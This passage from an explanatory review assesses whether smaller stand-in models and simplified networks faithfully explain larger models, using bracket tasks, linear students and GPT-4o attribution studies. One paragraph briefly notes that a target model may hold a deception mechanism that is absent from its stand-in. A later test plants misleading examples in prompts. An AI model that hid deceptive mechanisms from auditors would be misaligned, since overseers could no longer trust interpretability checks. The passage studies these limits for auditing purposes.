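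Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Ranking the 55 pairs by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (rank correlation of 0.94). A researcher with several candidates could reasonably pick the one whose log-odds best match the target's, then test its attributions separately.

Similar internal activity is a worse guide to whether models share reasons. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each part of the text as it computes its output, and people sometimes read them as explanations. The downloadable models had very similar attention weights, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's weights explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions. This is partly because attention can't be negative, so it can't show which answer a sentence favours. But even when only the size of a passage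 sentence's effect was considered, attention explained just 12% to 14% of the variation.

### When one model's evidence matches another's

An average over thousands of questions can hide cases where a stand-in works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such cases, using Qwen 2.5-14B as the stand-in for GPT-4o, by measuring how strongly Qwen's answer to each question depended on any one sentence in the passage. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. For those questions, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the other questions, the two models had the same most influential sentence only 47% of the time.

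Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the good cases. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence, for instance because two sentences each support it and deleting one leaves the other.

The method also works much better when Qwen answers "true". A passage usually states a true fact in one sentence, but an answer of "false" often depends on information missing from the passage, which deleting text cannot reveal.

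The stand-in is least helpful for explaining a model's mistakes, which are often what auditors care about most. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time across six closed or remotely hosted targets, even on the questions where Qwen depended most on one sentence. When both gave the same wrong answer, the figure was 66% to 80%. An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can at least check whether the two models agree before using Qwen's explanation.

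A similar problem arises when researchers search for dangerous mechanisms inside a stand-in. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal algorithms. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, the target may still have one.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

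Even a stand-in built from the target's own parts can match the target on familiar data but not on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) found this with simplified versions of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

The main task used sequences of brackets such as ([])[], in which every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket in the right order. There were 20 types of bracket, and the training sequences nested them up to 10 deep. The network had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. To do this, it had to find the most recent bracket that was still open and identify its type.

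The test sequences came in three main kinds:

- **Familiar structures** have a pattern of opening and closing brackets that appeared in training, but with different bracket types.
- **New structures** have patterns that did not appear in training.
- **Deeper nesting** goes beyond the training limit of 10.

The original network was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Its first layer seems to compute each position's nesting depth. Its second layer uses that depth to look up the matching bracket. To find the match, the network gives each position two lists of 32 numbers, called a query and a key, and compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions.

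One of the simplifications used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most. It worked as follows:

1. Collect the second layer's queries and keys for 1,000 training sequences.
2. Find the four directions that capture the most variation.
3. Discard everything in the queries and keys outside those four directions.
4. Run the network with these reduced lists and compare its predictions with the original's.

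The simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still got almost all of those structures right. Someone who judged the original by its simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

The errors suggest why. Matching brackets are always an odd number of places apart, and whether a position's depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features of the queries and keys. The simplified network kept that feature but lost some of the finer detail about depth, so when it looked up the wrong position, that position tended to be an even number of places from the right one. The coarse information was apparently enough on familiar structures.

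Another simplified version of the network used only the best-matching position, whereas the original also gives some weight to other positions. The simplified version closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. So a simplified model can also make the original look better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. One component helped to copy names that had appeared earlier in a program. Simplifying it left 75% of the original network's correct character predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. However, there was no visible gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, or when networks that followed simple written commands had to use a familiar verb in new combinations.

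#### Where the error comes from

Part of the problem may be that Friedman and colleagues chose the four directions using training data alone, so the directions couldn't include anything the network uses only for new inputs. They also suggest that the simplification can drop a feature because it varies too little, even though the network needs it for harder cases.

Later work on a related method supports the first explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that tools like the sparse autoencoder in the readable reward model also become less faithful on new kinds of input, because the network starts to use directions that the learned features don't cover. Adjusting the tool to the new inputs without retraining it worked at least as well as retraining.

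Familiar data can still help predict how a network will behave on new data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 networks to judge whether sequences with one type of bracket were balanced. On unfamiliar sequences, the networks fell into groups that followed different rules, and their internal patterns on familiar sequences predicted which rule each would follow. The patterns predicted the rule even when the network didn't use them to carry it out.

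*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a more general result. If a simplified explanation is wrong in some rare region $A$, a modest change in the inputs can expose the error. The changed distribution is

$$\widetilde P=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda P(\cdot\mid A)$$

where $P$ is the original distribution and $\lambda$ is the share of new inputs drawn from $A$. Suppose that $A$ contains 1% of the original inputs, and that a student always disagrees with its teacher there and agrees everywhere else. Its agreement rate is 99%. If $\lambda=0.2$, the disagreement rate becomes $0.8\times0.01+0.2\times1=0.208$, and agreement drops to about 79%.

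The theorem guarantees that a damaging shift exists, but real inputs may never shift that way, so it is more practical to test explanations on shifts that seem likely. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of how models change during training, recommends treating an explanation as a hypothesis that should predict when a model will fail.

### A faithful student that predicts badly

A student can match its teacher and still mislead people about the world, even without distribution shift. Eshbaugh showed this with his linearity score, the R-squared of the best linear student's fit to a network. As a check, he trained a network on $y=x\sin x$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The best straight line through this symmetrical curve is flat, and the score was about zero, as expected.

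On medical insurance cost data, the linearity score was 0.92. The network predicted real costs with an R-squared of 0.87. A linear model trained on the real costs reached 0.78, while the linear student reached only 0.67.

Eshbaugh explains this by saying that the network's advantage over a linear model lies in the part of its behaviour that the student misses. That can explain why the student is less accurate than the network, but not why it is less accurate than the plain linear model. Write the real cost as $y=f+e$, where $f$ is the network's prediction and $e$ is its error. Least-squares fits on the same data add up, so

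$$\text{best line for }y=\text{best line for }f+\text{best line for }e$$

If the network's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the inputs, the last term is zero. The student and the plain linear model are then the same line, and both score 0.78. The further drop to 0.67 means that the network's errors have a linear pattern. It might, for example, predict too little for older people and too much for younger ones.

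If all the figures describe exact fits to the same people, this pattern accounts for 11% of the variation in costs, the difference between 0.78 and 0.67. Adding it back to the network's predictions would raise their R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Perhaps the fits weren't exact, or the figures come from different groups of people. Either way, the result seems to reflect a flaw in this network or this comparison more than a general weakness of linear students.

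A second experiment tested the student under distribution shift. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then measured its root mean squared error on the extremes.

| Income range | Student's fidelity to the network | Network's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
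| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest income range, fidelity fell by more than half although the network's accuracy barely changed. Eshbaugh takes this to mean that the network is very nonlinear there. Part of the fall might instead occur because the network's predictions vary less within a narrow income range, which would lower R-squared even if the stand-in model's errors stayed the same size.

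In the highest range, fidelity was about the same as in the middle, but the student predicted prices better than the network did. This would help someone using the student to estimate prices, but anyone who judged the network by the student's accuracy would overestimate the network, and they could not detect the mistake from the fidelity score.

### Small models that explain GPT-4o

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for stand-ins. Explanations of GPT-4o made with small models reached over 90% of the fidelity of those computed on GPT-4o itself. The aim was to save money, since a single LIME explanation can take 1,000 runs of the model, and explaining 50 long prompts on GPT-4o could cost more than $100. Small models cut the cost by up to about 88%.

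The method has two safeguards. Before using a small model for a task, the researchers test it on up to 50 inputs and require its explanations to reach at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own. Then, for each new input, they check whether both models give the same answer. If they do, the researchers compute the explanation on the small model; otherwise, they pay to compute it on GPT-4o.

Fidelity here is how accurately an explanation from LIME or the related method Kernel SHAP predicts GPT-4o's outputs on altered copies of the input. On six datasets covering sentiment, fake news, exam questions and short written answers, explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B scored above 90%.

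This seems to conflict with the median attribution fidelity of 0.45. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o. Several other differences between the studies probably matter more.

An explanation can predict the right label for an altered input even if its weights are wrong, as long as the total falls on the right side of the threshold. Attribution fidelity, by contrast, compares the size of every change. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original label on 80% of the altered copies, and its own explanation predicts 88% of the labels correctly. An explanation that always predicted the original label would be right 80% of the time, which is 91% of the first explanation's accuracy, without identifying any important words.

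The safeguard limits small-model explanations to inputs where the models' answers match, which excludes the cases where stand-ins do worst. Chlenski and colleagues included questions on which the models disagreed. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because attribution fidelity rose only to 0.59 on questions that both models answered correctly.

The tasks also differ. A few strongly positive or negative words may be enough for almost any model to classify a short film review. A BoolQ passage can contain several sentences relevant to the question, so models can differ more in which ones they use.

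Liu and colleagues also tested the explanations in practical uses, which avoids some of the problems with the fidelity score. In one test, they removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, explanations from small models let them remove 55% of the examples, compared with 60% for GPT-4o's own explanations. They describe this as 92% of the best result. But they could remove 46% by choosing examples at random, so the small models' explanations gave about two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations gave.

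In another test, planted misleading examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews to below 80%. Removing the examples that a small model's explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal. A stand-in that identifies roughly the right examples is good enough for finding bad ones in a prompt, even if it would be a poor guide to how much GPT-4o relies on each sentence of a passage.
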